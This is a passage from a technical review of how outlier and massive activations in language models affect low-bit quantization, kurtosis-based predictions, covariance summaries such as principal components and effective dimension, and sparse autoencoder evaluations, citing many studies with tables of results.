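update dominance = ‖F(h)‖ / ‖h‖

Rotations preserve length, so they cannot change this ratio. When the ratio is large, the new update sets the rounding step, and the older content of the hidden state gets too few quantization levels. Zhao and colleagues therefore use 8-bit activations in the affected layers and 4-bit activations elsewhere, which improves QuaRot and two similar methods on Llama models.

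The derivation assumes that the model rounds the running sum after every layer, whereas QuaRot rounds only the inputs to the weight matrices. The extreme down-projection inputs in the same layers are a simpler explanation for the error. If they are the cause, a stored prefix should remove most of the benefit of the 8-bit layers.

### Floating point and 4-bit training

Floating-point formats give each number its own exponent, so a large value doesn't reduce the precision of the others. But a value can still exceed the format's range. In float16, for example, Gemma 3's activations can exceed the limit of about 65,000 and become infinite, ruining the output. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has a far wider range but less precision. Near 60,000 its values are 256 apart, so when a block adds 100 to a channel of that size, the sum rounds back to the old value.

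A 4-bit floating-point number can take only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so it needs a scale to represent other ranges. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale, and the whole matrix has one more scale. If the largest value in a block is an outlier of 60, the block's scale is 10, and any value in the block with a magnitude below 2.5 rounds to zero. The token's other blocks are unaffected. The older MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales.

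With scales this fine, rotation matters less. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the matrix multiplications in 4 bits. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. Its loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it.

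NVIDIA used 16-by-16 Hadamard rotations only when computing the gradients of the weights. In smaller tests, rotations brought no measurable benefit in the forward pass. The gradient of a weight is a sum over tokens:

gradient of W(j, k) = sum over tokens t of X(t, j) · G(t, k)

where G is the gradient at the output. The blocks follow the direction of the sum, so each one holds the values of a single channel at 16 tokens. An outlier dimension with a steady value is harmless in such a block, but a spike at one token can erase the other 15. This may be why rotation helps there and not in the forward pass, although NVIDIA's own explanation is only that 4-bit numbers already have enough range in the forward pass. NVIDIA also kept 16% of the linear layers in 16 bits, because training diverged when every layer used 4.

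*ReQAT* (2026), which fine-tunes models in 4 bits, draws the same line between the formats. It rotates blocks for MXFP4 but not for NVFP4.

In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) trained language models in FP4 without rotations or 16-bit layers among the internal matrices. They widened the range of the block scales by using the sign bit, which a scale never needs, as an extra exponent bit. Their eight-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than one trained with NVIDIA's recipe on the same 189 billion tokens.

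The outliers were still present at step 30,000, when the inputs to the last four down-projections reached 48,384, compared with 1,408 in a model trained in 16 bits. Training can therefore succeed despite very large activations if the number format can represent them. Hu and colleagues simulated the new format in software and trained each model once. They also cite experiments with up to a trillion tokens in which similar models still needed 16-bit final layers.

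Both teams trained hybrids of attention and Mamba-2, a recurrent design. Recurrent models tend to have weaker outliers, so pure transformers may need more protection.

Dong and colleagues tracked outliers during NVFP4 training. In the first few thousand steps, large values appeared briefly in one channel after another. By step 15,000 they had settled in a few fixed channels, much as the largest channels in Pythia do. Software therefore needs to locate them only occasionally. Dong and colleagues compute the rounding error in these channels and add it back, and they keep the most sensitive matrices in higher precision. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, this reduced the loss gap relative to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%.

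### Kurtosis as a predictor

If outliers cause the damage, kurtosis should predict which models quantize badly. Some studies of whole models support this, including Nazari and colleagues' comparison of softmax and recurrent models. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) report in *Advancing Model Refinement* that the model Park's team trained without outliers also lost less accuracy at 4 bits than one trained with Adam.

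Sander and colleagues had reported a similar advantage for fine-tuning with the Muon optimizer, but later withdrew that finding. Their software had silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so they had compared AdamW with itself.

The relationship is also strong within a single model. Czakó and colleagues measured how unevenly magnitude is spread over the channels, a quantity related to kurtosis. The square of this measure correlated above 0.97 with the rounding error of LLaMA2-7B's matrices, after they excluded four matrices with exceptional outliers or errors, three of them down-projections.

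Kurtosis can be misleading even for a single vector, because it depends on all the large values together, while the rounding step depends only on the largest. If 41 of 4,096 Gaussian channels with standard deviation 1 are set to 10 or −10, the kurtosis is 26 and the crest factor is about 7. A vector with the same kurtosis but a single outlier has a crest factor of nearly 18, so its rounding step is two and a half times as coarse relative to its RMS.

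Low kurtosis also doesn't guarantee that a token's content survives quantization. After a Hadamard rotation, the normalized first token of LLaMA2-7B has entries with magnitudes of about 1.37 and 0.35, and its kurtosis is about 1.8, well below the Gaussian value of 3. Four-bit rounding still erases the rest of the token's content.

The strongest evidence against kurtosis as a predictor comes from Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*. They trained models with six optimizers until all had the same loss, then quantized weights and activations to 4 bits by simple rounding. The models had performed about equally well before, so differences in accuracy afterwards reflect the damage:

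| Optimizer | Accuracy after quantization, 760M parameters | 1.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| AdamW | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Scion | 53.7% | Not trained |
| PSGD | 52.1% | Not trained |
| Muon | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| SOAP | 46.2% | Not trained |

Models trained with Shampoo had the highest ratio of largest to median activation but lost the least accuracy when quantized. Models trained with Muon had the lowest ratio and lost far more accuracy. Kurtosis was no better than the ratio at predicting accuracy loss.

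Vlassis and colleagues explain this by how errors travel through the network. Each layer receives an error from the layers before it, amplifies or shrinks it, and adds its own. Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of 1% and passes on what it receives unchanged. The final error is 17%. If each layer instead adds only 0.5% but multiplies the incoming error by 1.2, the final error is about 53%. A model with smaller outliers can therefore have a larger final error.

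They propose measuring the total error at the last layer instead, which correlates strongly with accuracy. This error is less useful as a forecast because measuring it requires quantizing and running the model.

The test is also narrow. Vlassis and colleagues computed kurtosis only at the output of the last block, not at the inputs they rounded. The models' feed-forward blocks square positive values before the down-projection, which could create outliers that a measurement at the last block would miss. The models also follow the design of OLMo 2, and Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. Kurtosis may be a better predictor in models with more extreme outliers.

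Muon's poor result suggests that Muon alone may not be enough to make a model easy to quantize. Park's team did train an outlier-free model with Muon, but they also replaced the separate normalization gains with a single one.

Weight quantization provides a separate counterexample. Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, rounded only the weights of Pythia-160m, at 154 points during its training:

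| Training step | Perplexity in full precision | Increase with 4-bit weights | Increase with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

The excess kurtosis of the weights peaked at 27.9 around step 87,000 and then fell to 3.3, while the damage from 4-bit rounding kept growing. Outliers in the weights therefore can't explain the growing damage.

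We can infer little from this about activations, because Armstrong left them in full precision. Activation outliers may even have become more dominant over the same period, as they did in the larger Pythia-410m.

Armstrong argues that the cause must be specific to the 4-bit grid, because 8-bit rounding did almost no harm. But a 4-bit step is about 17 times as large as an 8-bit step, which makes the squared rounding error nearly 300 times as large. The final damage, measured in loss rather than perplexity, is about 230 times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so ordinary rounding noise could account for both. The damage at 8 bits also grew sevenfold after step 77,000. The model may have become more sensitive to small changes in its weights, and kurtosis doesn't measure that sensitivity.

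Errors of the same size can also vary widely in the damage they do. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the hidden state to 3 bits at one block and tested whether models could still copy a repeated sequence. The models kept 0.1% of their accuracy, compared with 68% when random noise of the same size replaced the rounding error. Rounding to zero always removes signal, whereas random noise partly averages out.

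Perplexity understates the damage that remains after rotation has brought kurtosis close to 3. With 4-bit activations and the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% in four models, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%. The models lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model in the test had given. Of the correct answers that all the other models had also given, three models lost only 6% to 9%, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%. Random noise of the same size removed the same kinds of facts, so rare knowledge seems to be vulnerable to any disturbance of the activations, with or without outliers.

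## How outliers distort covariance-based summaries

A few hidden states with very large norms can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in the covariance matrix. They can therefore distort any summary computed from that matrix, including principal components and estimates of how many dimensions a model uses.

### The variance share of a rare, long token

Suppose a fraction p of tokens have massive activations, and their hidden states all lie a distance M from the other tokens' average, in the same direction. Along that direction, put the ordinary tokens at 0 and the massive ones at M. The mean is pM, so the massive tokens lie (1 − p)M away from it and the ordinary ones pM away. The variance is

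p · (1 − p)²M² + (1 − p) · p²M² = p(1 − p)M²

When p is small, this is almost pM². Halving the frequency of these tokens halves their variance, but doubling their distance quadruples it.

In texts of 128 tokens where only the first token has massive activations, p is 1/128. If M is 3,000, close to the length of LLaMA2-7B's first-token hidden state, and the other tokens lie about 50 from their own average, the first tokens contribute a variance of about 69,800, while variation among the other tokens contributes 2,500 across all channels. The first tokens therefore account for about 97% of the variance, although they make up less than 1% of the tokens.

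Longer texts dilute the effect. With 2,048 tokens per text and the same distances, the share falls to 64%. Delisle and Tan measured this in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, where PC1 held 87.6% of the variance in 128-token chunks, 66.6% in 512-token chunks and 33.0% in 2,049-token contexts. If we start from 87.6% and change only p, the formula predicts 64% and 31% for the two longer lengths. PC1's share therefore depends on the researcher's choice of text length as well as on the model.

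### PC1 with and without the first token

Leaving out the first position of each text is a simple way to test where the variance comes from. Delisle and Tan did this with Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and recomputed PC1 each time:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning-of-text token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
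| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no beginning-of-text token | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual special token, the first position accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance. Pythia and Qwen also have very long hidden states at other positions. First tokens make up about 1.3% of the tokens in such passages, while tokens with unusually long hidden states make up 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. If every first token has an unusually long hidden state, dropping the first position still leaves about a third of the tokens with such states in Qwen and more than half in Pythia.

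The formula shows why so few tokens are enough. In Qwen, PC1 holds over 700 times as much variance as all the other components combined, so removing two-thirds of the long tokens should lower its share only to about 99.6%. The same calculation gives about 92% for Pythia-1.4B. Both predictions are close to the measured shares.

Gemma's share drops to 14.9% when the special tokens are also excluded, which suggests that its beginning-of-text token was not always first in the stored array. Excluding a fixed position is therefore unreliable, because a tokenizer setting can make it fail, as also happens in Llama without the special token.

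Excluding tokens by the norm of their hidden states is safer. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan dropped every token whose hidden-state norm was more than five times the median. This removed 0.8% of tokens, about one per 128-token context, and cut PC1's share of the variance in layer 18 from 99.1% to 2.5%. The threshold matters more near the end of the network. In layer 30, a threshold of 20 times the median removed no tokens and left PC1's share at 75%, while a threshold of five times the median reduced it to 7.9%.

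### Rogue dimensions in cosine similarity

Cosine similarity fails for a different reason. It is a sum over channels:

cos(u, v) = sum over channels j of u(j) · v(j) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this sum to measure how much each channel contributes, averaging over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the channels that contributed most and computed the squared correlation between the new similarities and the original ones, which is 1 if removing the channels doesn't change which pairs look alike.

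| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the top channel | Agreement without the top channel | Agreement without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
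| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word one fixed vector. No single channel dominates these vectors, so the problem doesn't come from cosine similarity alone.

A rogue dimension can raise the cosine similarity of all pairs of tokens, and it can also determine which pairs look similar. If one of 768 channels is at 50 for every token and the others vary independently with standard deviation 1, two unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.77. All tokens then look alike, but the most similar pairs stay roughly the same. GPT-2's top channel behaves much like this. It accounts for most of the average similarity, but removing it preserves most of the differences between pairs. In BERT, a single channel also almost entirely determines which pairs look similar.

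Massive activations are the main source of distortion in covariance, but they distort an average cosine similarity less, because dividing by the vectors' lengths gives every pair equal weight. If only the first of 128 tokens is affected, about one random pair in 64 includes such a token. Steady outlier dimensions are therefore the main source of distortion in cosine similarity.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardizing each channel, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, largely corrects cosine similarity. Afterwards, the similarities matched human judgements of word similarity better, and the apparent loss of quality in later layers disappeared.

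Standardization works less well on a channel with massive activations, because they inflate the standard deviation. If the activation is 2,000 on one token in 1,000, the channel's standard deviation is about 63. Dividing by 63 shrinks ordinary activations of size 1 to 0.016, which hides whatever they represent. Excluding the tokens with massive activations when computing the standard deviation avoids this.

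### Effective dimension

Researchers often summarize a covariance matrix by estimating how many directions the hidden states use. One measure is the participation ratio, computed from the variances λ along the principal components:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The participation ratio is 100 when the variance is spread equally over 100 directions. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the ratio can't exceed 1/w². At w = 0.97 the limit is 1.06, even if the other 3% is spread over thousands of directions. Counting the components needed to explain 90% of the variance gives a similar result of 1, since PC1 alone explains 97%.

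Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted components this way at every layer of a range of models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers and recovered near the end. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, it fell gradually.

Despite the collapse, simple linear classifiers could still read a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, from the hidden states with an accuracy of about 0.9 or higher for English at almost every layer. Li and Subramani also found that the collapse coincided with extreme activations, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

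The choice of tokens probably explains the value for Llama, which is unexpected because Llama-3-8B does have massive activations. Li and Subramani collected hidden states only at the words they wanted to classify, and Llama's massive activations occur mainly on the beginning-of-text token, which is not a word. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia don't add such a token by default, so a sentence's first word can carry the massive activations and enter the sample. Gemma, like Llama, does add one, and Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. The split between sharp and gradual compression therefore matches which samples contained massive activations, and need not reflect a difference in how the models organize language.

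Li and Subramani tried to change a word's grammatical form by adding the difference between two categories' average hidden states, and this worked less well in the compressed layers. Massive activations could also cause this. If 2% of the words in one category and 1% in the other come first in their sentence, and each of these words has an activation of 8,000, the difference between the averages includes 80 units unrelated to grammar.

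### Compression valleys

The low effective dimension of middle layers is sometimes called a compression valley. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in all eight Qwen, Llama and Mistral models they studied, with nearly all the variance in the middle layers lying along one direction. They suggest that these layers distill the input into "abstract, compact signals".

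Massive activations are a simpler explanation, and they also account for a difference between the model families. In the Qwen models, effective dimension starts high, falls and then rises again, while in Llama and Mistral it is already low in the first layers. Massive activations appear in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B but only in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2.5-7B, and late layers cancel them in most models. Effective dimension is therefore low in roughly the same layers where massive activations are present.

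Pythia-160M shows the same pattern across its layers. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 10% of the variance after the first layer, 59% after the third, and more than 90% from the fourth to the eighth. It fell to 45% by the eleventh and rose to 64% after the twelfth. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed near 4% to 5% across all layers. Delisle and Tan cite Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026) as showing that hidden states with large norms can similarly make one direction dominate when the activations are not centred.

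The length filter in Qwen3-8B provides the most direct test. With all tokens included, PC1 holds 99.1% of the variance in layer 18, so the participation ratio is at most 1.02. After the filter removes 0.8% of the tokens, no component holds more than 2.5%, so the ratio is at least 39, because it cannot be lower than one divided by the largest share. At least in this model, the other 99% of tokens are not confined to one direction.

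Low effective dimension can also mean that the hidden states really do vary in few directions. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured participation ratios at the control token that ends a chat prompt, just before the model complies or refuses. The ratios were between 8.6 and 14.7 across four models, and were much higher at ordinary words in the three models where both were measured. Standardizing the channels raised Llama-3.1-8B's ratio only from 10 to 14, but raised it from 1.5 to 89 in another sample from the same model where a few channels dominated. A small increase after standardization suggests that the low dimension is real, while a large one points to outliers.

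### Why some measurements look clean

Outliers do not dominate the variance in every study. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the largest channel holds about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across their models) and that the top five hold about 19%. When they clipped these five channels at three standard deviations from the mean, the models' ranking did not change on either measure of effective dimension.

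The figure is low mainly because Chakraborty and colleagues measured the last layer, after most models have cancelled their massive activations. Their own layer-by-layer plots show the collapse in the middle layers. They don't say whether they measured before or after the final normalization, which also matters. In Pythia-160M, that normalization alone lowers PC1's share from 64% to 6%, because it gives all token vectors about the same length.

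Their check on outliers, which clips values more than three standard deviations from the mean, would be weaker in a middle layer. If the massive activation in the 128-token example with M = 3,000 lies in a single channel, that channel's standard deviation is about 264, so the clipping limit is almost 800 above the mean. After clipping, the first tokens would still hold about two-thirds of the variance, down from 97%.

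Reporting variance by channel instead of by direction also makes it look less concentrated. Reblitz-Richardson found that one channel held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the participation ratios in the same samples were 1.0 and 1.5. These results are compatible if the dominant direction spans several channels that become massive together, as channels 788, 1384 and 4062 do in Llama-3-8B. A direction spread equally over three channels could hold all the variance while each channel held only a third.

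The same Llama model can show little sign of outliers when the sample takes only one token from the end of each text, because such a sample contains no first tokens. When Reblitz-Richardson took only the last word of each request, the participation ratio was 97, compared with 1.5 in the mixed sample. The control token at the end of the prompt also showed little sign of outliers.

Centring removes the contribution of an outlier dimension that is steady across tokens, but it hardly changes that of a massive activation. If a fraction p of tokens has a massive activation of size M, it contributes pM² without centring and p(1 − p)M² with it, a difference of less than 1% when p is 1/128. Tokens with massive activations also pull the mean towards themselves. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component and the average hidden state have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.95.

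The method used to handle outliers can reverse a research finding. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction linked to refusal lies in a subspace linked to moral content. After standardization, the overlap was 0.20, above the 0.10 for control directions. Removing the dominant channels instead gave an overlap of 0.21, but the overlap for the controls was between 0.45 and 0.55, so refusal appeared less related to moral content than the controls were.

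Comparing a cosine similarity with those between random directions doesn't solve this if the random directions are drawn from the same covariance matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost all such directions point along the dominant direction, and the 95th percentile of their pairwise cosine similarity is 0.995. A similarity would have to exceed that value to stand out, so the test can't identify meaningful similarities. In OLMo-3, which has no dominant channel, the 95th percentile is 0.26.

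### Covariance-weighted importance of weights

Some compression methods use activations to decide which weights matter. If D is a change to a weight matrix and x is an input to it, the output changes by Dx. The average squared change over tokens is

error = mean of ‖Dx‖² = trace(D S Dᵀ), where S = mean of x xᵀ

S is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which is the covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. The mean is kept because the layer multiplies the raw input. Changing a single weight on channel j by δ produces an error of δ² · S(j, j). A weight therefore looks important if its input is large on average, whether or not the input varies.

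RMSNorm limits how much a sink token can contribute to S. Before the learned gain, it gives every token the length √d, so a token type that makes up 1/128 of the data contributes 1/128 of the trace. But much of that contribution can fall on one channel. The normalized first token of LLaMA2-7B has the value 55.1 in channel 1415, which adds 55.1²/128, or about 24, to that channel's mean square, compared with a mean square of 1 for the average channel. In short texts, weights that multiply channel 1415 would therefore seem much more important than average, unless the gain shrinks the channel.

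The down-projection has no such limit. Czakó and colleagues found that massive values in LLaMA2-7B's matrix inputs occur almost only in the input to the down-projection, while the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrices mostly receive steady outlier channels. Suppose one neuron has the value 1,500 at one token in 128, and the inputs at the other tokens have length 10. That neuron accounts for more than 99% of the trace of S. Since the layer has 11,008 neurons, a weight applied to that neuron looks about two million times as important as a typical weight applied to any other.

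Czakó and colleagues reported measurements consistent with this, but they rounded both weights and inputs to 4 bits, so they did not isolate the effect of changing the weights. The error in the down-projections of layers 2, 31 and 32 was far above the trend in the rest of the network. A few tokens caused the excess in layers 2 and 31, while several tokens had large inputs in layer 32.

A high score is sometimes justified. The super weight in LLaMA2-7B takes input from one of these extreme neurons, and removing the corresponding weight in the original Llama-7B halves the model's accuracy. But the score overrates small changes in extreme values. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141, yet Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their means without affecting perplexity. A change of 141 adds about 19,900 to the squared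 error at that token. If the other channels have a root mean square of 0.5, this is about 20 times their combined squared length. The next normalization divides out most of such a change, but the layer error is computed before that step.

Fisher information takes the rest of the network into account, because it uses the gradient of the model's predictions. Treating tokens separately, the score of the weight from neuron j to channel k is

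F(k, j) = mean over tokens t of g(t, k)² · x(t, j)²

where g is the gradient at the layer's output. When a down-projection creates a massive activation, the large input x raises the score. The later normalizations shrink g, by a factor of about 90 if the token becomes 90 times as long, which would reduce the score by a factor of about 8,000. But attention sinks also collect gradients from many later tokens, which raises g again. The formula alone can't settle which effect is larger. Computing the scores with and without the sink tokens would show how much these tokens affect the ranking.

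### Does high variance mean importance?

To test how much information about a text PC1 carries, Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on averaged hidden states from eight models to recognize sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy was between 79% and 86% with the full hidden state, but 38% to 40% with PC1 alone, which is close to chance. Removing PC1 from the full hidden state changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, although PC1 held most of the variance.

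PC1 mostly measures the length of the hidden state. In Pythia-1.4B, its value at a token correlates above 0.999 with that length. PC1 also predicts little about the model's behaviour. A linear prediction of the model's uncertainty about the next token explained at most 6% of the variation using PC1 alone, and between 60% and 78% using everything except PC1.

The model can still depend on PC1. Delisle and Tan replaced its value at every token with the average over all tokens, and separately with the average for that position in the text. The table shows the loss on the next token:

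| Model | Unchanged | PC1 at its overall average | PC1 at its average for the position | PC2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 |

Using the overall average removes the massive activations from the sink token and gives every other token a small share of them, which harms all five models. Using the average for each position keeps the sink token distinct, and GPT-2, Llama and Gemma then work as well as before. In these three models, nearly all of PC1's useful variance is the fixed difference between the sink token and the other tokens. Pythia and Qwen still perform worse than before, probably because some of their massive activations occur at positions that depend on the text.

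A model may therefore need a high-variance direction even if that direction doesn't represent content. A direction's variance is also a poor guide to how much removing it harms the model. In GPT-2, PC2 holds at most 3.3% of the variance, but removing it raises the loss by 0.29, more than a third of the increase from flattening PC1. Removing a random direction raises the loss by only 0.01.

Timkey and van Schijndel set each channel to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. The channels that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed the predictions most, although this mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's outlier dimensions severely damaged the model, but they disabled them in every layer at once, which removes much more of what the model relies on.

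Even without outliers, a direction's variance can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the hidden state from one request to a similar request with different moral content. Copying the highest-variance component of the moral subspace reproduced only 1% of the full swap's effect on refusal and 5% of its effect on moral judgement. Copying the top three components reproduced 31% and 46%. The experiment used only 23 pairs of requests and these figures have no confidence intervals, but a later analysis of 42 pairs gave similar results. Removing outliers therefore makes variance describe the typical token better, but researchers still need to change a direction to test whether it affects behaviour.

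## Massive activations in sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the features that a model stores in superposition. An SAE is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the hidden state has channels, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million directions on GPT-4. They used a design called TopK, which computes

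z = TopK(W(x − b))
x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x is the hidden state, x̂ is its reconstruction, and W and b are learned. TopK keeps the k largest strengths z and sets the rest to zero. Each d is a learned direction of length 1, and researchers treat these directions as candidate features of the model. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². TopK fixes the number of active features, but the loss does not penalize large strengths.

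To score a feature, researchers replace the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the model finish its prediction, and record the loss. Then they set that feature's strength to zero at every token and run the model again. The increase in loss is the feature's importance. Researchers use these rankings to choose which features to study further, for example when tracing how a model produces an answer.

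Delisle and Tan tested how massive activations affect the reconstruction error and the ranking. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using five random seeds for most of them. Each SAE had four features per channel and 64 active features per token. They used Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens as training text, short enough for massive activations to dominate the variance.

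### Total and content error

The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. The error at each token has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU(total) = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

where each FVU on the right is the error in that part divided by the variance in that part. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, and Delisle and Tan found that it accounts for less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

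FVU(content) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for a fraction w = 0.99888 of the total variance, so content FVU should be about 893 times total FVU, and the measured ratio is 891. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained. A reconstruction that got PC1 exactly right and replaced everything else with its average would explain 99.89% of the total variance.

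| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAE is the best of these five by total FVU but the worst by content FVU, while the Gemma SAE goes from worst to second best.

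The same gap appears in DINOv2, an image model, where total FVU was 1.3% and content FVU was 34%. Delisle and Tan then moved the massive activations into an extra "register" token, which they left out of the SAE's data. PC1's share of the variance fell from 96% to 4%, and total FVU rose to 41%, close to the content FVU of 43%, so total FVU had been low almost entirely because of the massive activations.

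### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose a hidden state consists only of an amount a along the PC1 direction v. A single feature pointing along v can rebuild it, but so can two features that lean to opposite sides:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both features have strength a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. This works for every u and every angle θ below 90 degrees, so infinitely many pairs reach zero error. The TopK loss is the same for all of them, so the random starting weights can decide which pair the SAE learns. If a second SAE learns a pair with the same θ but with a direction perpendicular to u in place of u, its features have a cosine similarity of only cos²θ with those of the first.

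Delisle and Tan prove this for an isolated signal. In trained SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the rest of the hidden state, they found that between 38 and 106 partly aligned features, which they call tiles, together reconstruct the signal.

The cancellation also makes each tile look more important than it is. If cos²θ is 0.1, removing both features of a pair leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves 2.5a². Nine-tenths of the larger error lies outside PC1, because the removed feature no longer cancels the sideways part of the remaining one.

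To check that this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan removed only the part perpendicular to PC1 from each of the 50 most important features, one feature at a time. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact, yet it caused 88% to 100% of the full damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing only the sideways parts of Qwen's top 50 features together raised the loss by 2.0, while removing only their parts along PC1 raised it by 4.4. Removing the features one at a time gave increases that summed to 5.1 for the sideways parts and 0.3 for the parts along PC1. This difference is expected from the two-feature example, because removing a whole group of features also removes most of the remainders that removing a single feature leaves uncancelled.

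### The least reproducible features rank highest

Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if an SAE trained from a different seed has a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, whereas about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have no match. The most important features are also shared less often than random ones in Qwen and three of the Pythia models, where only 4% to 13% of the top 50 are shared.

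How often a feature is shared across runs depends on how closely it aligns with PC1. Features whose squared cosine with PC1 was below 0.01 were shared at the ordinary rate for the dictionary. Tiles, which have intermediate squared cosines, were shared at most 2.6% of the time. The few features that pointed almost straight along PC1 recurred in every run, but half of the ten models had no such features. Tiles make up about 1% of active features, but their share of the total importance is 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary.

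These results seem to contradict *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that features recurring in nearly every run matter most. Removing these features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues drew features at random from each group, whereas Delisle and Tan looked at the top of a ranking. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility over the whole dictionary. In GPT-2, sharing was 5.5% in the top 50 but 60% in the top 300, so a random sample would mostly miss the low sharing at the top.

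Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features together span roughly the same subspace in every run. Individual features can therefore be arbitrary even when the subspace they span together is not.

The method of removing a feature also affects the result. Setting a tile to zero is a drastic change at a sink token, where the tile's strength is normally large. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each nonzero strength with another nonzero value of the same feature. This raised sharing among GPT-2's top 50 to 83%, but only to 28% in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen. Massive activations hardly vary between texts, so in GPT-2 the replacement values were probably close to the originals.

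Much of the damage in GPT-2 also seems to occur at a single prediction per passage. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position from the loss used for ranking, sharing in the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

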